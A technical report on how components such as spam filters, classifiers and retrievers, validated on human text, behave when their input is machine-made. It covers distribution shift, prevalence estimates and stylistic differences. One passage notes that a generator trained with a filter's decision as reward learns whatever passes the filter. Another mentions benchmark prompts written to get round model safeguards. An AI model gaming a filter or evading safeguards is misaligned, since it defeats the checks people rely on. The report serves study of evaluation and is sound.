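# Machine-generated text and data as inputs to AI components validated on human inputs

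## Learned components and the human-made data behind them

A learned component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system. Email services, search engines, online shops and chat assistants each contain several. Developers built many of these components using data that people produced, such as emails, web pages, search queries and exam essays. A growing share of the text that reaches them now comes from other AI systems. A component trained and tested on human-made input may not work as well on machine-made input.

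Four types of component do most text processing. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, as when an email program files messages under "personal" or "promotions". A filter, such as a spam filter, passes or blocks its input. A retriever takes a query and returns the best-matching documents from a collection, as the search box on a shop's help pages does. A scorer returns a number for quality or rank, such as a mark from 1 to 6 for a language student's essay. These types overlap, since many filters are scorers with a cut-off. When one service's output becomes another's input, the first is upstream and the second downstream, so a translation model may be upstream of a spam filter.

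### Training, testing and the usual measures

To build a spam filter, developers collect thousands of emails and ask people to label each one "spam" or "not spam". They set some aside as held-out data and train a model on the rest, which means that an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then count the finished model's errors on the held-out emails, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers now usually start with a model that has already been trained on a large, general body of text and continue its training on labelled examples of the specific task, a step known as fine-tuning.

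Many components turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A retriever of this kind computes embeddings for the query and every document, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Classifiers and filters typically output a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a decision threshold, the score at which the component acts. In a spam filter, a lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more real mail.

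Suppose a held-out set contains 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, and the filter blocks 90 emails, 80 of them spam. Precision is the share of blocked emails that are spam, 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the share of all spam that the filter blocked, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.84 here and drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that the filter blocked, 10 out of 900, or about 1%.

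Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. The model assigns a probability p to each word or word fragment given the text before it, and perplexity is exp(−average of ln p). A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every word or fragment with certainty, and a perplexity of 50 means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among fifty equally likely options. Some programs that try to detect AI-written text rely on perplexity.

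### What a test score covers

A held-out score estimates a component's average performance on the population of inputs from which the developers drew their test data. It is a good estimate for more inputs of the same kind, but at best a guess for other kinds. A component's validated range is the kinds of input on which somebody has measured its performance and found it acceptable.

A more basic difficulty than small samples is that many different rules can separate the training examples perfectly and still classify other examples differently (Ren, Raghavan and Garg 2026, *Hitting a Moving Target*). If all the spam in a training set happens to contain clumsy spelling, a rule about spelling and a rule about fraudulent offers get the same perfect score. The two rules give different answers when a fraudster has a chatbot write the email, because the spelling is no longer clumsy.

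Detectors of AI-written text are also classifiers, and their accuracy can fall when the text they judge changes. Ren and colleagues ran output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through Pangram's commercial detector, which labelled only 34% of it as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Human writing also changes over time. When they trained an earlier word-frequency method on abstracts from 2010, it attributed 15.1% of the sentences in 2020 abstracts on the preprint server arXiv to language models, though the true figure was close to zero.

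A learned component can make more errors in use than in validation even when every input comes from a person. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, Pangram's freely available detector, which was fine-tuned from a general language model. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human text in a benchmark as AI-generated. On real web pages from before 2022, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Those flags were almost certainly errors, because Pangram's stronger commercial model flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same years, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. The false alarms also clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

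People who publish a test collection normally describe its language, subject matter and dates. Hardly any said that humans had written it, because until about 2022 there was very little else to collect. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) traces the queries in the best-known test collections for search engine research back to real users. The queries in MS MARCO came from Microsoft's Bing, those in Natural Questions from Google, and an older set from AltaVista. Pezzuti and colleagues write that the field has always implicitly assumed α = 1, where α is the share of queries that people type themselves. The same assumption underlies the field's measures of user satisfaction and its models of how users behave.

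The condition is also hard to restore. Any text collected from the internet in 2026 may be machine-made, so, as Ren and colleagues note, recent writing with a guaranteed human author has become expensive to obtain. Nobody has measured how a component performs outside its validated range, so on machine-made input it may be worse, biased, unaffected or even better.

### Systems assembled from services

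A single out-of-range email does little harm, but the problem is more serious when developers chain AI services together, because a component in the middle may never receive human-made input. In a customer-service line, for example, one model might transcribe the call, a second summarise the transcript, a classifier route the summary to a department, and a filter check the reply that another model has drafted. If the classifier and the filter passed their tests on messages from customers and letters from staff, those tests covered almost none of the input they now process.

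K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most developed argument for building AI this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that highly capable AI could consist of "comprehensive AI services" rather than one general agent. These would be a growing collection of task-focused systems that together cover every task people want done, including developing new services. In his example, a self-driving car with a conversational interface would contain separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting meaning, and he expected the same principle to extend to AI research. He held that developers should train narrow components in depth and reuse them across many applications, partly because this would give engineers more control. In a single black box trained from end to end, the separate functions might not be identifiable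 or open to intensive training and testing. He also warned that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour. Testing parts separately helps only if a component's test results still hold when its input comes from another service, which is harder to guarantee when components are reused in new contexts.

### How much of the input is already machine-made

For web text, the most careful estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes regular snapshots of the public web. They ran detectors over the pages and used a statistical model to correct for false alarms and misses. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, and the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8% for English-only pages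 and 17.0% for pages with no English, and 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 27.5% among the least-linked sites, mostly small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% among the most-linked. A retriever that indexes university websites will therefore probably have a much smaller share of such pages in its index than one that indexes local traders' sites.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Like Visokay and colleagues, they used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but they gave the raw share of flagged pages, without correcting for AI text that the detector misses. In the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. If it did equally well for Pew, the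 correction would raise 10% only to about 14%. The threshold probably matters more. According to its methodology notes, Pew set the cut-off at a score of 0.2 to match Pangram's commercial model. At that setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. A stricter cut-off misses more lightly edited text. The two teams also extracted text differently, since Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other boilerplate. How much each difference contributes is unclear.

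The higher figure also has weaknesses. It relies heavily on one detector, Open Pangram, because the study's other detector, the perplexity-based Binoculars, was hardly better than chance at separating AI pages from human ones on real web text. The model cannot distinguish a change in the detector's hit rate after 2022 from a change in the amount of AI text without making assumptions. However, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, which biases the estimate downwards. A cautious reading is that between a tenth and a third of English pages are AI-generated. Neither study covers text behind logins or inside apps, which leaves out much of social media.

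New pages contain more machine-made text than the web as a whole because many older pages predate ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew monthly samples of newly archived pages from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest English paragraph from each. By mid-2025, it classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew's group of pages spans more than three years of publication, while Dolezal and colleagues measured single months. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports a higher estimate from the marketing firm Graphite, which judged 49.9% of new English-language articles in early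 2026 to be primarily AI-generated. This estimate deserves less weight than the others because it covers only articles and comes from a company that sells search optimisation.

The shares are higher in scientific writing, though they measure only LLM assistance. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million open-access papers without using a detector. They started from 379 words, among them "these", "potential" and "delves", whose use had jumped in biomedical abstracts after language models arrived. For each word, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many papers would contain it without LLMs. By December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend predicted 33%. Even if every assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts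 must have had help. One word gives a loose minimum, but almost every assisted paper contains at least one word from a large enough set, so the minimum for the whole set approaches the true share.

This method found signs of language-model help in 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts in December 2025. In a simulation with known answers, its error was less than 0.02. A publisher's survey, in which over 70% of respondents reported using such tools for writing in mid-2025, is consistent with these figures. The main risk comes from extending the trend, because the estimate would be too high if people picked up the chatbots' vocabulary and too low if they avoided the telltale words. More important for anyone who runs a component on these papers, a paper counts even if only one paragraph was polished. The share in random 255-word passages was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods.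 Most of this literature is therefore mixed input, human work with an unknown amount of machine editing.

Estimates vary widely across fields and methods. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share of astronomy papers with traces of language-model use at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, but a different assumption about the background of ordinary prose could raise the 2025 figure by as much as 26 points. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated only about 10% for all papers published in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 52% for full biomedical papers that year. The last two estimates cover different populations and use different methods. Estimates that simply count the excess use of marker words come out too low, because many assisted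 papers contain none of the chosen words and many unaided ones contain them anyway.

Word lists also become outdated. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that newer models have dropped "delve" and "intricate" and now favour other words, and that their estimates depended on the words they selected. They had first tried trained classifiers, which mistook about 20% or more of genuine abstracts for machine output.

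There is no comparable number for search traffic. Pezzuti and colleagues write that the human share of queries is "rapidly diminishing" but give no percentage. An AI agent can lower that share by breaking one person's question into several searches. Search companies have seldom released detailed query logs, partly for legal and ethical reasons, and the logs researchers have record human searches.

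## Kinds of distribution shift when a machine writes the input

When a machine writes the inputs instead of people, the inputs may look different, harmful items may become rarer, and familiar features may stop indicating what they used to. A distribution shift is any such difference between the inputs and answers in a component's tests and those it encounters in use. Researchers distinguish several kinds because a correction that works for one can give badly wrong results for another.

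### Human and machine authors as distributions

Let x stand for an input, such as an email, and y for its right answer, such as "spam". A joint distribution gives the probability of every pair of x and y. Call it H(x, y) when people write the inputs and G(x, y) when a generator does. If a share m of the traffic is machine-made, the component meets a mixture:

D(x, y) = (1 − m) · H(x, y) + m · G(x, y)

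Tests on human-made data describe the case m = 0. Using a single distribution G is a simplification. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) describes a family of distributions, one for each combination of model, prompt and decoding settings (the rules a model uses to pick its next word). The inputs can therefore change while m stays constant, for instance when a supplier updates its model.

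A joint distribution of inputs x and answers y can be split in two ways. H(x) · H(y|x) multiplies how often each input occurs by how likely each answer is for that input. H(y) · H(x|y) multiplies how often each answer occurs by how likely each input is given that answer. The standard kinds of shift each change one of these pieces. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used the same name for different things and different names for the same thing. This section follows their definitions but uses "label shift" for what they call "prior probability shift".

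In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so G(x) differs from H(x) while G(y|x) equals H(y|x). Suppose a phone company's customers start asking a chatbot to write their complaints. The messages become longer and more formal, but a complaint about a double charge still belongs with the billing department.

In label shift, the proportion of each correct answer changes but the distribution of inputs with a given answer does not, so G(y) differs from H(y) while G(x|y) equals H(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January the model flags 5% of patients, because more people have the disease, though it looks the same on an X-ray. Similarly, a rudeness classifier would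 face label shift if staff began using a model to draft their replies and it was rude less often than they were, provided that its rude replies read like theirs. That condition is hard to meet, so pure label shift is probably uncommon in machine-generated text.

Concept shift changes the relation between the input and the right answer, so that G(y|x) differs from H(y|x). For example, a software project might use a classifier to separate reports of real bugs from mistaken ones. A person who lists exact steps to reproduce a fault has usually run the program and seen it fail, but a generator can write equally exact steps for a bug that does not exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the exact reports from people describe real bugs and 30% of those from generators do. If three-quarters of the exact reports are machine-made, only 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30, or 45%, describe real bugs.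 The best guess for such a report then changes from "real" to "mistaken", though the text is the same. A rise in the machine-made share is enough to cause this, even if the generator does not change.

Whether concept shift occurs depends on what counts as the input. The text of a complaint determines which department should handle it, whoever wrote it, but the text of a bug report does not determine whether the bug exists. Even when the full text determines the answer, a component relies on a limited set of features, which can stop predicting that answer. For example, a spam filter may rely on clumsy spelling, which machine-written spam may lack.

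Moreno-Torres and colleagues define each kind of shift as a change in one factor of the joint distribution while the other stays constant. They mention cases in which both change, but set them aside as rarer and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Switching from human to machine authors will often change both, since the generator's bug reports differ from human ones in style and in what an exact list of steps implies.

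### A worked filter example

This example uses a hypothetical filter for harmful messages. Its developers measured a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on human-written messages, 10% of which were harmful. The table compares 10,000 of those messages with 10,000 from each of two generators.

| Author of the messages | Harmful messages | Harmful and blocked | Harmless and blocked | Precision |
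|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 0.67 |
| Generator A: 1% harmful | 100 | 90 | 495 | 0.15 |
| Generator B: 10% harmful, false-positive rate 0.15 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,350 | 0.40 |

Generator A produces pure label shift. The filter handles harmful and harmless messages exactly as well as before, but 85% of the messages it blocks are now harmless. Counting both missed harmful messages and false alarms, it makes 550 errors on the human messages and 505 on those from generator A, so its overall error rate falls slightly while its precision drops sharply. Reviewers who check every blocked message would mainly notice the drop in precision.

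With generator B, the share of harmful messages is unchanged, but the harmless messages look different. Perhaps the generator adds safety warnings that mention weapons or overdoses, and those words trigger the filter. Errors rise to 1,450.

Operators seldom have correct labels for live traffic, but they can count how many messages the filter blocks. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the new share of each label from such counts if the shift is pure label shift. If q is the harmful share, this filter blocks 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) of all messages, so q is the blocked share minus 0.05, divided by 0.85. For generator A the filter blocks 5.85%, and the formula gives the correct 1%. For generator B it blocks 22.5%, and the formula gives 20.6%, about double the true figure, because it assumes a false-positive rate that no longer holds. An operator who trusted this estimate might lower the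 threshold to catch harm that isn't there, and so block even more harmless messages. As Lipton and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate the new shares from unlabelled data without assuming something about what has changed.

### How a pooled score hides the problem

A component's error rate over all traffic depends on m, the share of its inputs that are machine-made. If the component makes errors on 5% of human-made inputs and 25% of machine-made ones (again invented figures), its overall error rate is 0.05 × (1 − m) + 0.25 × m. When a tenth of the traffic is machine-made, the overall rate is 7%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. When half is machine-made, it is 15%, although the error rate on machine-made inputs is 25% in both cases.

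An operator with a 10% limit on the error rate would see no breach until m reached 25%, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages in August 2026. The average error rate can also hide a single bad generator among several good ones, or rise because more of the human inputs are difficult. Separate error rates for each source avoid these problems but require a record of where each input came from.

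### Reweighting human test data

A team that has only human-made test data may still try to predict how a component will perform on the mixture. The classical method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) on each human example by a weight, D(x, y) ÷ H(x, y), so that examples count for more if their kind is more common in use than in the test set.

Suppose 10% of the human test messages are formal, but 40% of the messages the component receives in use are. Each formal test message then gets a weight of 4, and each informal one a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67. If the component makes errors on 10% of formal messages and 4% of informal ones, its ordinary test error is 4.6% and its weighted error is 6.4%. The weighted error correctly predicts the error in use if formality is the only relevant difference. Generators probably differ from people in other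 ways too, and the weights must reflect every difference that affects the component's errors.

The method also needs human examples of every kind of input that occurs in use. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the true loss when the original data cover everything in the new data, and is always lower when they do not. Inputs with no human counterpart have no test examples to weight, so the weighted sum leaves out their loss. If 30% of traffic is of a kind that people never wrote, and the component makes errors on 40% of it and 5% of the rest, the true error rate is 15.5%, but the weighted sum comes to 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%.

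*Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, warns that when few validation samples resemble the live inputs, those few receive most of the weight. If two of 1,000 human emails resemble half of the live traffic, each counts as 250 emails, and one error on either adds 25 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

It is hard to say in general whether human data cover machine-made text. A person could have typed any sentence that a model produces, but almost every long text is unique, so coverage depends on whether human texts lie close enough to machine-written ones in the features that matter. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that machine-written texts lie close together, human texts are more scattered, and the distance between the two groups is relatively large. This suggests that human data cover the output of some generators poorly. But because machine-written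 texts cluster tightly, fairly few labelled examples may be enough to cover them, at least until the generator changes.

Without coverage, concept shift is not well defined. It compares H(y|x) with G(y|x), and H(y|x) could be any value at all where people never write the input x. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that older error bounds therefore contain a term that nobody can estimate. The paper's replacement uses optimal transport to match each new input mainly with nearby old ones, then compares the answers within each pair. For example, it would compare a bug report in a format that people never use with the nearest human reports. This comparison is well defined, but its usefulness depends on a sensible measure of nearness.

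### What the domain-adaptation bound guarantees

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a classifier with two possible outputs that learns from one source of data and then works on another, and they gave as an example a spam filter that moves to a new user's mailbox. Apart from a correction for sample size, they proved that:

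new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + λ

The first two terms are measurable. The old error is the classifier's error rate on its original kind of data. The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of the same type, between how often the pair disagrees on the old inputs and how often it disagrees on the new ones. It therefore reflects only differences that this type of classifier could detect, and measuring it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new data that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If no classifier of the type can handle both, λ is large, and good results on the old data are no reason to expect good results on the new.

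The theorem guarantees that a classifier will do almost as well on the new data if it does well on the old, the two kinds of input look alike to classifiers of its type, and a single classifier could do well on both. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, not a prediction of it, so performance need not fall when the divergence is large.

The ceiling is often too high to be useful for machine-made text. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. If the best such classifier mislabels 10% of the inputs on each side, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 1.6, and half of that, 80 percentage points, is added to the ceiling. The easier it is to detect a generator's text, the weaker the guarantee for every component of that type, including those whose work does not depend on style.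 Kristanto and colleagues use the same bound to explain why detectors of AI text may fail on new models.

Another obstacle is the correction for sample size, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled samples from each distribution, the correction alone exceeds 20, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large neural networks, the theorem is therefore useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong. λ also remains unknown until somebody labels machine-made examples.

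### Neighbouring problems

Model collapse also involves machine-made data, but it concerns training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare things disappear first, because a sample of M texts contains, on average, less than one example of anything with a probability below 1/M. Later the models converge on a narrow range of outputs. In the paper's experiment, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text reached a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later generations that learned only from generated text were 20 to 28 points worse. Keeping 10% of the original data made the loss minor.

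Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* that model collapse depends on the proportion of synthetic data and on the human data. On one set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of the newly added data was synthetic, and the losses stopped growing when about half of it was. The problem considered here differs from model collapse because it can occur even if the component learns nothing from machine-made data. For example, a spam filter that hasn't been retrained since 2021 can still fail on an email written by a chatbot.

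Deliberate evasion differs from other kinds of shift because somebody chooses the input to get past the classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversarial classification, in which an opponent adapts to the classifier, among the settings where shift arises. An average error rate is a poor guide there, because a spammer can try a hundred versions of a message and send the one that gets through. A generator that only writes a reply is not searching for a gap in the filter. The distinction is less clear if developers train a generator with the filter's decision as a reward. Even if nobody meant to evade the filter, training will favour whatever passes it, so test results on the same model's ordinary output will be too optimistic.

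A detector of AI-written text predicts authorship, so Kristanto and colleagues set y = 0 for human-written text and y = 1 for machine-written text. For a spam filter, y is "spam" or "not spam", and authorship is a circumstance that may affect how well the filter works. An operator with no record of which texts are machine-written may use a detector to split the traffic and calculate a separate error rate for each group, but those rates can be badly wrong. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector that looked strong by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text above a random human one. When given 5,000 human texts from subject areas absent from its training data, it rated 60.4% of them as machine-written with a probability of at least 0.95. An operator who relied on it would have counted most of those human texts in the machine group.

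A component can pass on a factual error in its input without making a mistake itself. If a model that summarises phone calls writes that a customer was charged twice when she was charged once, a classifier that sends the summary to billing has answered correctly for the text it received. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for deployed models between a change in the population and a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data. Either can cause the same shift in the inputs, and the paper's experiments with simulated faults show that separating the two generally improves estimates of current performance. Similarly, a rise in summaries that report double charges might come from more billing errors or from more errors by the summariser.

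### Inputs on the boundary

This report covers inputs that are accurate but oddly worded. Suppose a model turns a patient's accurate account of chest pain into a list of coded fields, and a classifier trained on nurses' notes marks the case as routine. The error comes from the wording, since the content is correct. One can check this by rewriting the same facts as a nurse would and running the classifier again.

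A false statement in ordinary wording is normally a factual error rather than a distribution shift, as with the billing summary. The exception is when the component's job is to judge truth. If a misinformation filter learned that false claims tend to come with capital letters and exclamation marks, calm and fluent falsehoods from a generator will get past it. This is concept shift, because the relation between tone and truth has changed.

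Human text that a model has polished does not fit the formula for D, which puts every input into one of two categories. A third distribution could cover edited text, but editing ranges from a corrected comma to a complete rewrite. The detection method EditLens, which *EVIL-Detect for NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 6* (2026) lists as useful related work, estimates the degree of AI editing instead of giving a yes or no. For most downstream components, the degree will matter more than the label "mixed", since a light edit may leave the important features unchanged. Evidence from Holzwarth and colleagues suggests that most recent biomedical papers fall somewhere on this scale.

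The hardest case is a person who writes like a model. A component must treat this person's text the same as identical text from a machine, unless it has other information to distinguish them, such as an account history. If the component's errors come from the wording, both texts will be affected equally. If they come from concept shift, the author matters, because a person who lists exact steps to reproduce a bug probably did try to reproduce it, whereas a model may not have.

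Such writers also show that H is not fixed. Kristanto and colleagues assume that human writing is stable over, for example, several semesters, which seems reasonable for essays at one university. The assumption is less safe over a decade, as Ren and colleagues' false alarms on human abstracts from 2020 show. A human test set from before 2022 may therefore misrepresent today's human authors as well as today's machines.

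### From shift to failure

People often argue that since the input has shifted, performance must fall. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Machine-made inputs have a different distribution from the human-made inputs in the component's tests.
2. They differ in features that affect the component's output.
3. The difference moves inputs towards those that the component gets wrong.
4. Nothing else changes that would make up for the extra errors.

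The first premise is usually true, though it is harder to establish for an individual input than for a large sample. Many methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs rely on how uncertain a model is or how far an input lies from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both are the wrong measure, since a familiar input can be ambiguous and a distant one can still belong to the training distribution. The second premise is false for components that ignore whatever changed. For example, a program that identifies the language of a text will probably recognise French written by a chatbot as easily as French written by a person.

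The third premise is the weakest. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust a PFN* that, for a fixed model, the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of its mistake region, the set of inputs it gets wrong. Inputs can shift a long way among those the model gets right without changing accuracy, and if they leave the mistake region, accuracy rises. This assumes that the right answers stay the same, because concept shift changes the region itself. Across 14 shifts in tables, images and text, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. Accuracy rose in two cases, and the researchers classed seven as benign. None of these shifts came from a change to machine authors, so they show what shift can do in general, not how often generators cause harm. A shift to machine authors can also raise accuracy,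 since some detectors of harmful content score better on machine-written text than on human text.

In the filter example, generator A breaks the fourth premise for one measure, the total number of errors. So few of its messages were harmful that this total fell, even though precision collapsed. A perfect match between training and use is also not always best. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that a model can do better on new data when its training data come from a different distribution. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result for mixtures with different proportions in training and testing.

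An alarm triggered by any change in inputs is therefore a poor guide to failure. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a standard statistical comparison of old and new inputs raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign shifts. Their own monitor, designed to respond to harm, raised fewer alarms overall but still gave false alarms at least 92% of the time on two of the shifts. They attribute this to a limit on any monitor that uses features alone. Without correct answers for at least some of the new inputs, it can detect that the inputs have shifted but not whether they have shifted into the region where the component makes mistakes.

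## How machine-made text differs from human text

Whether a component makes more errors on machine-made text depends on which features differ from human text and whether the component uses them. Researchers have measured dozens of such features since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some of the differences are large, but few hold for every generator, prompt and kind of writing.

### Grammar and vocabulary

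In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the grammar of human and machine text while keeping topic and genre nearly constant. They cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human-written English texts, which ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first passage to six language models, asked each model for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 complete sets.

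Researchers counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber in human and machine text. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and passives without a named agent about half as often. This made its prose dense and noun-heavy, even when it was continuing a passage of informal speech. A classifier given only these features misclassified 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-generated. The larger models in the study were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

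Vocabulary differed even more. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, and "camaraderie" was 162 times as frequent as in the human text. Words like these would be unusual in a news report, though not in a novel.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found similar changes without generating any text. Using the same kind of trend projection as Holzwarth and colleagues, they found 454 words that were much more frequent in 2024 biomedical abstracts than projected, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak year for pandemic vocabulary. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory", while the 2024 words were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. The team concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had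 been processed with a language model. The later estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues are much higher. A topic classifier may need new categories for a new disease, but more frequent use of words like "crucial" should not affect it unless it learned to associate them with a topic.

Studies of vocabulary size seem to contradict each other. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 texts from people and eight openly available models in five domains, including Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts. Lexical diversity, or how varied a text's words are, was two standard deviations higher in the machine texts. Entropy, which here measures how evenly a text spreads its words and is unrelated to perplexity, was one standard deviation higher. Yet *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that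 people use a larger vocabulary of both words and phrases. In its larger collections, "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text.

Both findings can be true because the first is about variety within a text and the second is about variety across texts. A model may rarely repeat a word within an essay but use the same words in many essays. The inputs to a component that processes one text at a time would have a varied vocabulary, while the inputs to one that compares documents, such as a duplicate filter, would be unusually similar to each other.

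### Length, layout and predictability

Machine texts are often longer than human ones, but not always. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), 120 machine texts averaged 466 words and 240 human texts averaged 273. The longest human text had 490 words and the longest machine text 675. A classifier that reads only the first 500 words would have read every human text in full but cut off perhaps a third of the machine ones. The machine texts were shorter in *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), for which Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT for essays of about 200 words. Those essays averaged 248 and 254 words, while students' essays on the same topics averaged 339.

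Machine-generated text varies less in sentence length than human text. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, six models wrote more sentences of 10 to 30 words and fewer long ones than journalists did.

Chatbots also tend to use headings, bullet lists and bold phrases in their answers, in part because chat windows display such formatting neatly. Elsewhere, the formatting can appear as stray asterisks and hash signs, which a component trained on ordinary emails may never have seen. How much of this formatting reaches a component depends on the application as well as the model, since a developer can request plain text or strip the symbols. Models may also add remarks about the task. Reinhart and colleagues found "continuation" at 52 times the human rate in one model's output because some passages began by announcing that they continued the text. A downstream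 classifier would treat that announcement as part of the message.

Machine text is known for low perplexity, because a generator mostly picks words that it rates as likely, and similar models tend to rate the same words as likely. Perplexity matters downstream because some retrievers rank predictable text higher. Newer models do not always write more predictably than older ones. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured an average perplexity of 46.8 for GPT-4's output and 37.5 for that of the older GPT-3.5. Its prompts asked for positive and negative statements about 34 identity groups, often with added instructions to get round the models' safeguards. Among the harmless statements, 53% of GPT-4's contained profanity, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, so the difference in perplexity may not hold for text such as business letters.

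### Tight clusters and scattered human text

*Human Texts Are Outliers* finds that machine texts lie close together, as measured by the cosine distance between their embeddings. This distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In a collection with output from 27 models, it reports an average distance of 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a machine text and a human one.

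A distance of 1.60 is surprisingly large, since embeddings at right angles are only 1 apart. The gap may partly reflect the embedding model's contrastive training, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart. The study's other collection, which includes machine text disguised with misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases, gave 0.19, 0.87 and 0.79. In that collection, human texts were on average nearer to machine texts than to each other, which would put the cluster of machine texts inside the spread of human texts or at its edge.

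The measured difference between machine and human text depends on the features compared as well as the texts chosen. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human and 800 machine essays on the same topics, using one embedding for meaning and another for style. The machine essays were about as varied as the human ones in meaning (average distance 0.824 versus 0.825) but much more uniform in style (0.089 versus 0.348). For a component that responds mainly to meaning, these machine essays might be as varied as the human ones, but a component that relies on style would receive nearly the same input repeatedly.

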